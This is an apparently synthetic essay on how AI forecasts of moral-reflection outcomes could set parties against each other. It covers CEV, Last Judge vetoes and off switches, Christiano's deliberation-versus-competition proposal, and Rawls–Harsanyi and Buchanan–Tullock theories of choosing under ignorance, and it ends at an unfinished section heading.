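# Restoring uncertainty before choosing a procedure for moral reflection

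## Procedures for moral reflection, and what a forecast of their results changes

A reflection procedure is a specified way of getting from the values people hold now to the values they would hold after more thought. People revise their moral views when they learn something new, hear an argument, or notice that two of their convictions conflict, and they often regard the revised view as better. Most societies once tolerated slavery, and almost nobody defends it today. If present views contain equally serious mistakes, a society about to do something irreversible has a reason to reflect first, and it needs an agreed way to do so.

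Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed several procedures for moral reflection. As long as nobody can predict where a procedure would lead, people can argue about it on its merits, such as whether it gives everyone a say or allows enough time. Once someone can predict the result of each procedure, choosing a procedure amounts to choosing a result, and each party has a motive to back whichever procedure favours it.

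### Three reflection procedures

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, a post in a series on moral anti-realism (the view that no moral truths exist independently of what people value), divides a reflection procedure into an environment and a strategy. The environment is the options open to the people reflecting, and the strategy is how they use them. In the post's main example, one person retires to a comfortable house with a superintelligent AI adviser. They can question the adviser, talk with simulated philosophers, or run copies of their younger self that read the same books in a different order. The procedure ends when the person gives the adviser a precise specification of values. Procedures for whole societies have the same two parts.

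A citizens' assembly is the most familiar of these procedures. Organisers invite residents by lot and usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear experts and advocates over a series of meetings, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations. The timetable, witnesses and moderators make up the environment, and the members mostly choose their own strategy.

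The long reflection is a far larger procedure. *Long reflection*, a user-maintained entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines it as a hypothesised period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should first reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of its prospects) to an acceptable level. They think it should then hold off from any irreversible project of arranging the universe's resources until it has spent a long time considering what is valuable. Estimates of how long range from centuries to millions of years.

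Critics doubt that the two stages can be separated so cleanly. Eliminating nearly all existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and the enhancement of human minds. As the EA Forum Wiki records, the reflection was meant to come before these decisions. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt, who avoids the term "long reflection" because reflection may never form a distinct phase and may continue into the deep future. Advocates have also left most of the strategy undecided, including who would take part, how participants would resolve deadlocks and when they would stop. The term therefore covers a range of procedures that might produce different results.

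The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004. Without anyone having to meet, an AI would work out what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and had thought longer, and would act on that. LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, illustrates the word "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B, because he would have asked for it had he known.

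Details that look minor at the planning stage could change the conclusion that any of these procedures reaches. The *Rabbit Hole* post lists many: who else is present, in what order people meet new considerations, how an adviser words things, whether participants compete for status, and whether anything urgent is happening outside. Someone has to settle each of these before the reflection starts, using values they have not yet reflected on.

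### Why advanced AI makes the choice matter

The results of an ordinary citizens' assembly are rarely final, because a parliament may reject its recommendations and a later parliament may reverse those that were adopted. Advanced AI could make moral reflection much more plentiful and its results much harder to correct. In the essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expects computing power to become so abundant that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. These could have different starting points and methods. Forethought also warns of early lock-in, after which later generations could not bring about a very good future even if they wanted to.

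The choice of procedure would matter little if every sensible procedure led to the same conclusions, and there is a case for thinking that many would. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen if a country legalised it. If most moral disputes are like that, or rest on reasoning errors that people would admit once shown them, then better information and reasoning should lead people to agree whichever procedure they use.

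Forethought accepts that AI could clear away many disagreements of this kind but doubts that the rest would disappear. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With more powerful technology, someone who cares only about pleasant experience and someone who cares about satisfied preferences would start to build very different lives, and each might see the other's as a waste. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk, in which two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Methods of reflection also involve choices that no fact settles, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against a simple theory, or how far a person may drift from where they began. Forethought thinks people are more likely to reach shared moral beliefs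 if there are objective moral truths, though they might then decline to act on them.

This argument is based on how reflection ought to work. Nobody has run two long reflections from the same starting point and compared their conclusions, so divergence is still only an expectation, though a well-supported one. The conflict described below depends on that divergence.

Simulations that are easy to run also make outcome forecasts possible. An outcome forecast is a prediction of the verdict a reflection procedure would reach, made before the procedure is run. For example, before an assembly meets, an AI system might simulate its members, give them the planned evidence and estimate how they would vote. Even an inexact forecast can affect how people act, because a party only has to believe that one procedure is more likely than another to produce a verdict in its favour.

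### Three blocs and three procedures

Suppose blocs A, B and C must settle on one of three procedures, X, Y and Z, and reliable forecasts of their outcomes have just become available. Each number below is a bloc's rating, out of ten, of the world that would follow from a procedure's verdict, judged by the values the bloc holds now.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure X | 9 | 1 | 2 |
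| Procedure Y | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Procedure Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A backs X because X gives it 9, while Z would give it 5 and Y only 2. B backs Y for a similar reason. C backs Z because Z gives it 5, the most it can get.

None of the blocs has to mention the table. Suppose X is a citizens' assembly, Y a long reflection and Z a computed extrapolation like CEV. A can argue that living people who must answer for the decision should make it. B can reply that an assembly sitting for a few months will repeat the prejudices of its day, and that mistakes surface only in a debate across generations. C can say that both methods give the most persuasive speakers more influence, whereas a computation could count everybody equally. These are respectable arguments, and each bloc may sincerely believe its own. But if the forecasts for X and Y were swapped, A would have a motive to favour long reflection and B to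 favour an assembly.

Arguments of this kind are easy to find because many features of a procedure can be argued for or against. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* discusses one such feature, status competition. Without it, people might reflect more carefully, or their values might lose touch with what ordinarily motivates them and become more extreme. A bloc that knows the forecasts can use whichever argument supports the procedure it prefers.

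A and B would each give up 4 points by accepting Z, so both have reason to resist it, even though an outsider might think it the obvious choice. Z has the highest total, 15 against 12 for each of the others, and gives every bloc at least 5. It would also win a majority vote against either rival, since B and C prefer it to X while A and C prefer it to Y. But if the procedure needs everyone's consent, either A or B can refuse. If a vote is to decide, A can work out in advance that this kind of vote leads to Z, and has the same motive to contest the voting rule as it had to contest the procedure. The totals are also less authoritative than they seem, because adding up the points assumes that a point means as much to one bloc as to another. The disagreement doesn't depend on that assumption, since each bloc only has to compare the numbers in its own column.

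Another objection is that the blocs have missed the purpose of reflection, because someone who sincerely wants to learn what is valuable should not judge the possible answers by the opinions they started with. The *Rabbit Hole* post describes a spectrum from conservative reflection, which protects existing convictions, to open-minded reflection, which accepts whatever the process concludes. A wholly open-minded bloc would have no fixed column in the table. Forethought suspects that such people are uncommon, and that most people would expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or would see their more reflective selves as undesirably alien. It observes that politicians appoint advisers who already share their outlook. Forethought cites no survey for this judgement, but the conflict requires only that some blocs have convictions they mean to keep.

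### Impartial choice and two kinds of ignorance

A choice of procedure is impartial if it does not depend on whether the chooser belongs to A or B. People can aim for this by trying to be fair. The proposals below are instead meant to prevent choosers from knowing or affecting which option serves their own side.

Ignorance can do this in two ways. One is seat ignorance, in which a person knows what each option gives every party but not which party they are. John Rawls's veil of ignorance imposes this kind of ignorance. He used it to ask what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, treats Rawls's device as a special case of a wider class of rules that restrain self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain and lose.

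Under outcome ignorance, a person knows which party they are but not what each option will give anyone. Withholding forecasts creates this state, which is also the normal one for anyone who chooses a procedure before good forecasts exist. A chooser under seat ignorance can still see that Z gives nobody less than 5, but a bloc under outcome ignorance cannot.

Outcome ignorance may not last. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Forethought suggests that the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds itself up, could be the last time people are all ignorant of some crucial and long-lasting results. On this view, deals made before then tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later deals tend to reflect bargaining power.

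### Five proposals and two tests

Early commitment means that the parties bind themselves to a procedure before forecasts of its results exist. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues more generally that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out, so the parties must make them before they find out.

A forecasting ban forbids AI systems either to predict the results of reflection procedures or to disclose such predictions. Early commitment relies on choosing a procedure while its results are still unknown, and a ban would extend that period by law.

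Choosing a procedure by lot would prevent any bloc from swaying the choice through eloquence. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) describes a milder arrangement through a story in which the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus try to agree on a policy and let a random draw decide only if they fail.

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot. A randomly selected group would pick the procedure for moral reflection, though it need not do the reflecting itself. Athenian democracy used sortition to ensure fairness.

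Bundling puts many future decisions under one rule, so that no party can tell whether it will gain or lose overall. B might accept a rule that is bad for it on one question if it cannot predict how the same rule will affect it on the next fifty.

The first test for each proposal is whether anyone can carry it out. A commitment that must precede all forecasts is no use if the parties start negotiating only after the forecasts arrive, and a ban on forecasts has to cover predictions that people can make in private.

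The other test is whether the parties will keep to the arrangement once they can see the results. Suppose the three blocs commit to Z and then see the table. C is content, but A and B each learn that they gave up 9 for 5. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it at every later moment without outside compulsion, and so far nothing makes this one self-enforcing. In its 2026 essay on early agreements, Forethought argues that a great power that becomes confident of taking most of the world's resources by breaking a deal has little to fear from sanctions or a damaged reputation. Aldred looked in 2024 for work on how a country leading in AI could credibly promise to share power later, and found none on that exact question. Forethought has since discussed some candidates, including AI systems designed to enforce an agreement even against the party that built them, but it expects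 such mechanisms to be relatively untested when early deals would need them.

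## AI designs that rely on nobody knowing the result

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which introduced CEV, is the earliest detailed plan for getting people to agree on a reflection procedure while nobody knows its result. Yudkowsky asks what a superintelligent AI should do once its makers can reliably make it pursue a chosen goal. He wants the makers to build a program, called the initial dynamic, that extrapolates humanity's volition, rather than write in their own moral principles. The program would replace itself if humanity would want a different one.

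The initial dynamic would weigh wishes by how strong and settled they were, so a strong, settled wish among 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes proved too unpredictable, it would stop rather than guess. Yudkowsky treated even these rules as provisional. *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) announced the essay under its first title, "Collective Volition". In it, he joked that if he heard no objections before the singularity, when machine intelligence overtakes ours, he would assume that the entire species was happy with the plan.

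### Giving people nothing to fight over

One of the paper's seven stated aims is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky begins with an imaginary objector called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers, but they will delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it, so Dennis has to recommend a general policy. The rule partly resembles seat ignorance, although advisers still know who they are and only their proposals are anonymous. It would stop Dennis from asking for the world, but a member of the largest church could still propose that the AI follow whichever church is largest.

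In a harder case from the paper, al-Qaeda programmers are clever enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He would refuse if they told him to implement the Qur'an, so they would do better to tell him to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks they should follow this advice themselves, as he tries to do.

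He next sets aside the Dennises and the reckless, and asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He admits that he does not know. He expects that the projects would not know either, and that while this lasted "we could agree not to care". The agreement depends on no project knowing which creed, if any, the extrapolation would favour.

Parties can sign such an agreement even if they think their chances are unequal. Suppose two groups with hostile creeds are each 70% confident that a wiser humanity would adopt their view. Both would sign, even though their confidence adds up to 140% and at least one group must be too optimistic. A reliable forecast would remove at least one side's reason for signing. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, because he says he would not want the al-Qaeda programmers to discover that everyone ends up an atheist. He would rather they kept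 imagining that Islam would triumph and weren't tempted to meddle.

The argument leaves out many people who take part in real politics. Hibbard's (2005) first complaint in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* is that the theory discounts politics before the singularity. Some design choices also have consequences that anyone can foresee. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, imagines five people arguing over whose wishes should count. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights that follow present influence. Dennis wants to include the dead, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. Carol can tell which rule suits her without an AI forecast.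 The commenter adds that equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which would give them a reason to fight.

Arbital gained a defence of equal weights after this exchange. It calls "everyone now alive" a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out. Animals and the dead can be added later if the extrapolated wishes of the living favour it, but including them at the start by mistake might be permanent. This is a reasonable argument for a default, but it gives Carol no reason to prefer that default.

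*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) restates the aim of the 2004 paper and argues that if an AI's builders do their job correctly, it should not matter who they are. One commenter objected that reflection has no single end point and no neutral method. A defender replied that the essay only asks operators not to privilege their own current values over other people's, and that nobody yet knows how many arbitrary choices would remain. Yudkowsky had accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points. If they do, cautious projects have something to fight over, and they avoid conflict only because they don't know what the results would be.

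### Dice, off switches and three attempts

Some features of an AI program are arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number from which it generates its random choices. A different seed might possibly lead to a different future. Yudkowsky proposes choosing the seed by rolling thirteen six-sided dice. Nobody has a reason to contest the roll as long as nobody can tell which seed would suit them. He needs thirteen dice because his sample seeds are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. Twelve dice have only about 2.2 billion combinations, while thirteen have about 13 billion.

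His rule for the running program is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may not adjust the extrapolation to improve its answer, because that would amount to taking over the world. They may shut it down, vote on whether to shut it down, or leave that decision to somebody else. This right lasts until they finally set the AI going, after which they have no special role.

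The programmers might leave the decision to a Last Judge. They would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Yudkowsky tells a correspondent who feared that CEV might coerce minorities that the Last Judge would have to say yes first. The judge could not ask for amendments, so in the earlier example of the three blocs, a judge from bloc A could reject procedure Y but not turn it into X.

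A judge who can reject one design after another has more power than that. Such a judge could search through acceptable designs for one that suits them, which Yudkowsky compares to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour a party. He allows at least three attempts, "three being the traditional number", and treats more than three as a sign of incompetence. Picking one of N options takes log₂ N bits, so three attempts give about 1.58 bits of influence over the future, which he rounds to 1.6. Sixteen attempts, his example of excess, would give 4 bits.

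The limit of three attempts restrains a biased judge much less than "1.6 bits" suggests. Suppose each new design has an independent one-in-three chance of favouring bloc A, and the judge belongs to A and will reject any design that doesn't. With one attempt, A gets its way a third of the time. With three attempts the chance is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, and with sixteen it is above 99%. However, the judge must be willing to let the whole project fail if no design favours A.

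Yudkowsky does permit a different, limited search. If the first definition of what humanity "wants" gives no coherent answer, the program may try a few others, as long as it checks only for coherence and accepts the first good enough result. For example, it might vary how far it extrapolates people and choose between two orderings of the steps. Whom the answer favours plays no part in the selection, so a partisan has little opportunity to steer the result. Arbital adds a technical reason to keep any search short. If a dozen definitions had failed, the first to pass would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden.

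As a last restraint, Yudkowsky would sternly advise the al-Qaeda programmers not to check whether humanity ends up following Islam, and he would give the same advice to anyone else who builds such a system. Only their professional ethics would hold programmers to it. A programmer who looked anyway and disliked the answer could use the off switch, which the plan allows, and give safety as the reason.

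### Charging for speculation

The paper also announces a rule for SL4, a mailing list where readers discussed these ideas. Yudkowsky forbade members to argue about the output of CEV, or the kind of world it would create, unless they had donated to the Singularity Institute, which published the paper. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $50 bought a month, and $200 bought a year. Members who gave $1,000, including earlier donations, could speculate until the singularity.

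His stated reason was that people enjoyed arguing about morality so much that they would neglect the technical work. He remarked that anyone who wanted to know whether CEV would favour Democrats or Republicans should first worry about surviving. He did not say that forecasts would set the members against each other. The rule still worked as a small restraint on forecasting, but it had two weaknesses that a larger restraint might share. First, it charged members for talking about the result but not for thinking about it. Second, it exempted anyone who wanted to point out a problem, and many predictions about CEV can be phrased as warnings. He foresaw this, and threatened to bill anybody who smuggled in speculation by adding "which could be a problem if". He called the rule an experiment, but the paper was published at the same time as the rule, so it has no results to report.

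### Whether anyone should look

A Last Judge has to see the result that the rest of the plan keeps hidden. Yudkowsky has a general safety rule against trusting any part of an AI system until you have seen it work better than you do, and this seems to require looking at the outcome. But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines an American of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might rejoice that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might doubt abolition if it led to this. He is sure that something about even a very good future would horrify people today, so a judge's horror would be weak evidence that the AI had gone wrong.

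Yudkowsky imagines one such case, in which the extrapolated majority decides that infants should develop in whatever direction their own minds take them, even if they never become human adults. The judge would see grieving parents, read scholarly philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky does not expect this to happen, but he doubts that he would get ten such questions right. He leaves open whether the project needs a judge at all and hopes that a more complete theory of AI design would settle the matter.

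Arbital describes the same difficulty as a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, meaning the programmers' temptation to impose their own wishes. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built a CEV. They might look at the result, be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. But if they refused to look, they could miss a programming error that would turn their world into paperclips. The article suggests letting a single volunteer look at the result and answer 1 or 0, with no way to pass the programmers any other information after a 0. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off when the answer is 0, which would protect the secret but also give the volunteer a strong reason to answer 1.

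The article also describes a way to check the result without showing it to any living person. An AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, then separately extrapolates those of the people who contributed to the project. The extrapolated contributors may approve or reject the first result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation for everyone on Earth, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if those people had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors then vote again, and the AI shuts down if they reject the new result. Before they vote, the AI removes the fallback from their thoughts so that they judge only whether the result is intolerable and cannot bargain for a better one.

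This keeps living contributors ignorant of the outcome, but it gives them influence that no one else has. Their two votes choose among three endings, which gives them 1.6 bits of influence, the same as the three attempts of 2004. Arbital defends this privilege by arguing that people who would regret building a machine have no duty to run it. Someone outside the project might reply that the rest of humanity would also have to live with the machine.

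Arbital's article on CEV is more explicit than the 2004 paper about when the parties should agree. It describes two physicists whose values for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI or accept a figure in between, but they could agree to have the AI apply sound scientific reasoning and believe whatever follows. The article acknowledges that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if the AI never tells them the answer. It therefore presents CEV as a goal for parties to agree on now and build later, after a simpler AI has dealt with the immediate danger, with checks to keep the later builders to the plan.

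Not everyone who worked on the idea wanted to keep people from knowing the result. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a mailing-list post from August 2005, proposed repeating the extrapolation until successive results substantially agreed. Its author liked the plan because it explicitly involved living people in deciding their own fate instead of leaving the decision to a computation. They could hardly take part without learning where the process was heading, so the plan gives up outcome ignorance to obtain their consent.

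### What a Last Judge would miss

An off switch protects people only if whoever holds it recognises a bad result. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that no existing version of the idea removes the danger of choosing a bad goal and then building an AI that achieves it. The essay mostly considers a switch held by an extrapolated person, whereas the judge of 2004 is a living one. It says that a technical fault could stop the switch from working, or that reckless people who think their goal is obviously correct could remove it. If the switch kept stopping the AI, sensible people might also reasonably but mistakenly conclude that it was faulty, and disable it for fear that a rival would launch something worse.

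In the essay's main example, colleagues of a man called Steve ask an AI to extrapolate him and give the result a veto, but their definition of a human mind contains an error. The resulting being knows that it does not come from a real human, and is so uneasy about interfering in human affairs that it approves whatever humans have started, including an AI that will harm Steve. Steve does not object because he doesn't see what is wrong with the project's goal. If he had, he would not have joined. A living judge would avoid the error about Steve's mind but might easily miss the same problem with the goal, since a project is likely to appoint someone who finds its goal sensible.

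The essay's example of a bad goal is a parliamentary version of CEV, in which delegates representing everyone negotiate over the future. If the delegates cannot agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. A 2023 note on Arbital explains the problem with this design and credits Thomas Cederborg with finding it. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and the others value the best outcome at 1 and this hell at −100. Failure to agree is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others, so they would do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to cause harm. CEV's inventor, who signed the note, agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point for negotiation, and added that unenhanced humans probably should not try to implement CEV at all.

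People who accepted the parliamentary version before anyone noticed this flaw would have done so in good faith. People who don't know the outcome can agree to a bad procedure as easily as to a good one, and a judge might not notice the difference either. The essay compares a Last Judge to a seatbelt, which is worth having but becomes dangerous if the driver thinks it makes every crash harmless. It also points out that a judge who prevents technical failures could help a team reach a bad goal that it would otherwise have missed.

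### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an arrangement in which the parties don't need to share one reflection procedure from the start. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and try to resolve their disagreements, from competition, which includes business, political campaigns and war. Competition pushes people towards ideas that help them win, whether or not they would accept those ideas on reflection. He wants to keep the result of competition from shaping the result of deliberation.

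Pausing competition while people deliberate would mean halting economic development as well as fighting, because growth can also give one side a lasting advantage. Christiano would instead let competition continue through AI systems. Alice and Bob each have a trustworthy system that earns money, gathers influence and keeps its owner safe while its owner thinks. Once they know what they want, they tell the systems how to use what they have gained. Ideally, how Alice deliberates does not affect the resources she ends up with. Participants in the discussion of the proposal also considered binding agreements that would divide up space and rule out war before anyone had decided what to do with their share.

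If blocs A, B and C each had a secure third of the available resources, A could run procedure X for itself while B ran Y, and neither verdict would bind the other. This design would work even if everyone had seen forecasts of the verdicts. It works less well for wishes about what other people do. If A regards B's way of life as an atrocity, controlling a third of the resources will not satisfy A. The commenter who raised the problem of weights under Arbital's article made this point about CEV, noting that many people care about what happens in the world and not only about their own lives.

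The parties still need to agree on how to divide the resources before they know who will win. If Alice and Bob talk slowly while competition speeds up, the winner may be obvious before they finish, and the stronger party then has less reason to promise to treat the other respectfully. Christiano suggests some remedies that he admits are strange. Alice and Bob could quickly agree to avoid learning who is winning until they have reached a fuller agreement. They could also divide the resources much later, according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned the result.

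His strangest remedy produces seat ignorance. After winning, Alice simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If Bob would have run the same kind of simulation of her, Alice cannot tell whether she is the real winner or a simulation Bob is studying before he decides how to treat the real Alice, so she has a reason to be generous. The remedy needs extremely faithful simulations, and the winner has to choose to run them after winning, when nobody can force this choice.

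Commenters raised problems with the reflection as well as the sharing. Wei Dai asked whether people have deliberated as well as they have only because those who did it badly lost out to competitors. If so, societies without rivals might drift into bad habits of reasoning and never recover. He thought the future could easily lose more than half of its potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% to harder ones, and he saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck. Neither estimate comes from a model or a data set.

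Another commenter doubted that the AI systems could shield their owners from competition. In a strange enough situation, an owner may have no clear intention for the system to follow, so the system would have to ask, and the owner would have to think through the competition. Persuasion causes a similar difficulty, because people can both learn from and manipulate each other by talking. Alice and Bob could reflect separately for a long time, but when they met again, each would have to wonder whether the other had decided to become an adversary.

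Christiano does not expect the separation itself to be politically neutral. Limits on persuasion would hurt people with money for advertising and people whose views sound best in a shouting match, and he expects them to use those advantages to prevent the separation while they still can.

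## Theory: when not knowing makes a choice impartial

The people running Yudkowsky's cautious projects can agree because none of them knows which creed the extrapolation would favour. Christiano's Alice treats Bob well because she can't tell whether she has really won. Economists and philosophers have studied such bargains since the 1950s. They agree that ignorance can lead selfish people to choose fairly, but they disagree about what the choosers must be ignorant of and how a sensible person would then choose.

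### Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi imagined a person who judges a society without knowing which of its members they will be, and who has an equal chance of being any of them. He analysed moral judgements in this way in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls wrote on the subject, as he pointed out in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose the society has n members, and uᵢ measures how good member i's life is. The chooser's expected utility, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

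(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Harsanyi assumes that the chooser is equally likely to end up in any position, so their expected utility equals the society's average utility. A chooser who cares only about their own prospects will therefore pick the arrangement with the highest average, as a utilitarian would. Harsanyi also assumes that rational people maximise expected utility and that one can compare different people's gains and losses, at least roughly.

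Rawls calls the situation behind his veil of ignorance the original position. The people in it care only about themselves and their descendants, and they do not know even their own talents or special interests. Rawls gives them no probabilities. They follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst possible result for them is best. Any of them might turn out to be the worst-off person, so they judge every set of institutions by how that person would fare. Rawls calls this the difference principle. If two societies tie, the people compare the second-worst-off person in each, and so on.

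Harsanyi thought nobody could live by maximin. He describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst result of taking the Chicago job is death. A follower of maximin must therefore take the New York job, however small the risk of a crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that such a person could never cross a street.

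Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle directly. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the healthy patient would gain far more. Rawls defends such results by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replies that the doctor does not use the cancer patient as a means to anything by giving a scarce drug to someone else.

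A year before Harsanyi's critique, Rawls (1974) stressed in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and he gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. Harsanyi's antibiotic example is an objection to that argument because it concerns who should get what, but his example of the flight to Chicago is not. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about morality than about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities in order to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between persons, whereas Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, in which the chooser adds up utilities without regard to whose they are.

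Both rules lead to procedure Z in the example of the three blocs. They lead to different procedures if A and B design a fourth procedure, W, that suits them both and leaves C with 1.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure X | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Procedure Y | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Procedure Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Procedure W | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 | 1 |

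Harsanyi's chooser takes W, because two chances in three of an 8 outweigh one chance of a 1. A chooser who follows maximin chooses Z, and would do so even if W gave C a 4, so that C lost only one point while A and B gained three each. Harsanyi's chooser would accept W even if C's rating fell to 0. Accepting W at that rating is easier to defend if C's members merely dislike how others live than if C's members themselves live in misery. Harsanyi's calculation also requires the ratings to reflect attitudes to risk, so that a bloc values a certain 5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. If the blocs are more cautious than that, Z looks better.

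### Uncertainty under lasting rules

Rawls's veil is hypothetical. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for a kind of uncertainty that people actually face. They observed that a constitution settles how a society will make many later decisions, and that the people choosing it know who they are today but can't predict which side they will be on in each later vote. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people are self-interested and that the rules will last. They don't need to compare one person's utility with another's, because each person considers only their own expected costs, and a change in the rules counts as an improvement if everyone consents to it.

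Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* applies this to the number of votes a decision should require. External costs, the losses a person expects from decisions others make against that person's wishes, fall as the required number rises and reach zero when everyone has a veto. Decision-making costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, climb steeply near unanimity because each person can hold out for better terms. A rational person chooses the rule with the lowest total of the two. Some invented figures for a group of five illustrate the choice.

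| Votes required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External costs | 40 | 24 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Decision-making costs | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 41 | 27 | 19 | 20 | 40 |

Three votes out of five give the lowest total here. If a bad decision would do ten times as much damage, the totals become 401, 243, 127, 65 and 40, and the same person prefers unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity wherever a collective decision could take away established rights. A verdict that fixes the values of the whole future would surely be such a decision. But unanimity would let either bloc A or bloc B refuse Z, and it rewards stubbornness the most.

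Buchanan and Tullock's argument also depends on people being unable to identify the members of future majorities. They mention one exception, a person who can reasonably expect to be dictator and so foresees no external costs from dictatorship. A bloc that expects to win every vote is in much the same position. A reflection procedure may also produce only one major verdict, in which case a losing bloc has no later votes in which to recover.

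### Two kinds of ignorance in the table

Buchanan and Tullock's constitution-makers know who they are, as the blocs still would if the forecasts were withheld. But the constitution-makers also know a good deal about their options, for example, that a veto protects whoever holds it. Blocs without forecasts may know nothing comparable about X, Y and Z.

Suppose only these three procedures are available. Under seat ignorance, a chooser who treats the three columns as equally likely expects 4 from X, 4 from Y and 5 from Z. A cautious chooser notices that only Z guarantees a 5. Everyone therefore picks Z, whose ratings total 15.

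Under outcome ignorance, the blocs see no ratings. If the three procedures look alike to A, it has no selfish reason to oppose B's choice, but it also has no reason to pick Z. A blind pick selects each procedure a third of the time, so the total averages (12 + 12 + 15) / 3 = 13. Bloc A would average 5.3, B 5, and C only 2.7. The blocs avoid a quarrel, but on average C does much worse than it would under Z.

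Withholding forecasts produces only outcome ignorance. Seat ignorance would require the members of A to forget that they belong to A, which for a group united by its convictions means forgetting what they believe. People can try to reason as if they had forgotten, and laboratory researchers have placed volunteers behind an artificial veil of ignorance, but no rule about AI systems can make the members of a real party forget which party they belong to.

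Releasing part of a forecast can be worse than releasing nothing, because it can revive the blocs' disagreement even when they still can't tell some of the options apart. Suppose the blocs learn that Z would give everyone a rating of 5. They also learn that one of X and Y would give A, B and C ratings of 9, 1 and 2, and that the other would give them 2, 9 and 1, but not which is which. A random choice between X and Y then averages 5.5 for A, 5 for B and 1.5 for C. A may therefore prefer the random choice to Z, while C insists on Z and B has no preference.

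A forecaster could instead publish all the ratings without the blocs' names. The blocs would learn that X gives one of them 9, another 2 and another 1. If each bloc thought it was equally likely to have any of the three ratings, it would expect 4 from X or Y and 5 from Z, as under seat ignorance, and all three would choose Z. This would work only while nobody could guess which ratings belonged to which bloc. If A has its own AI system and knows that X is a citizens' assembly, it could probably work this out.

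### Moral convictions

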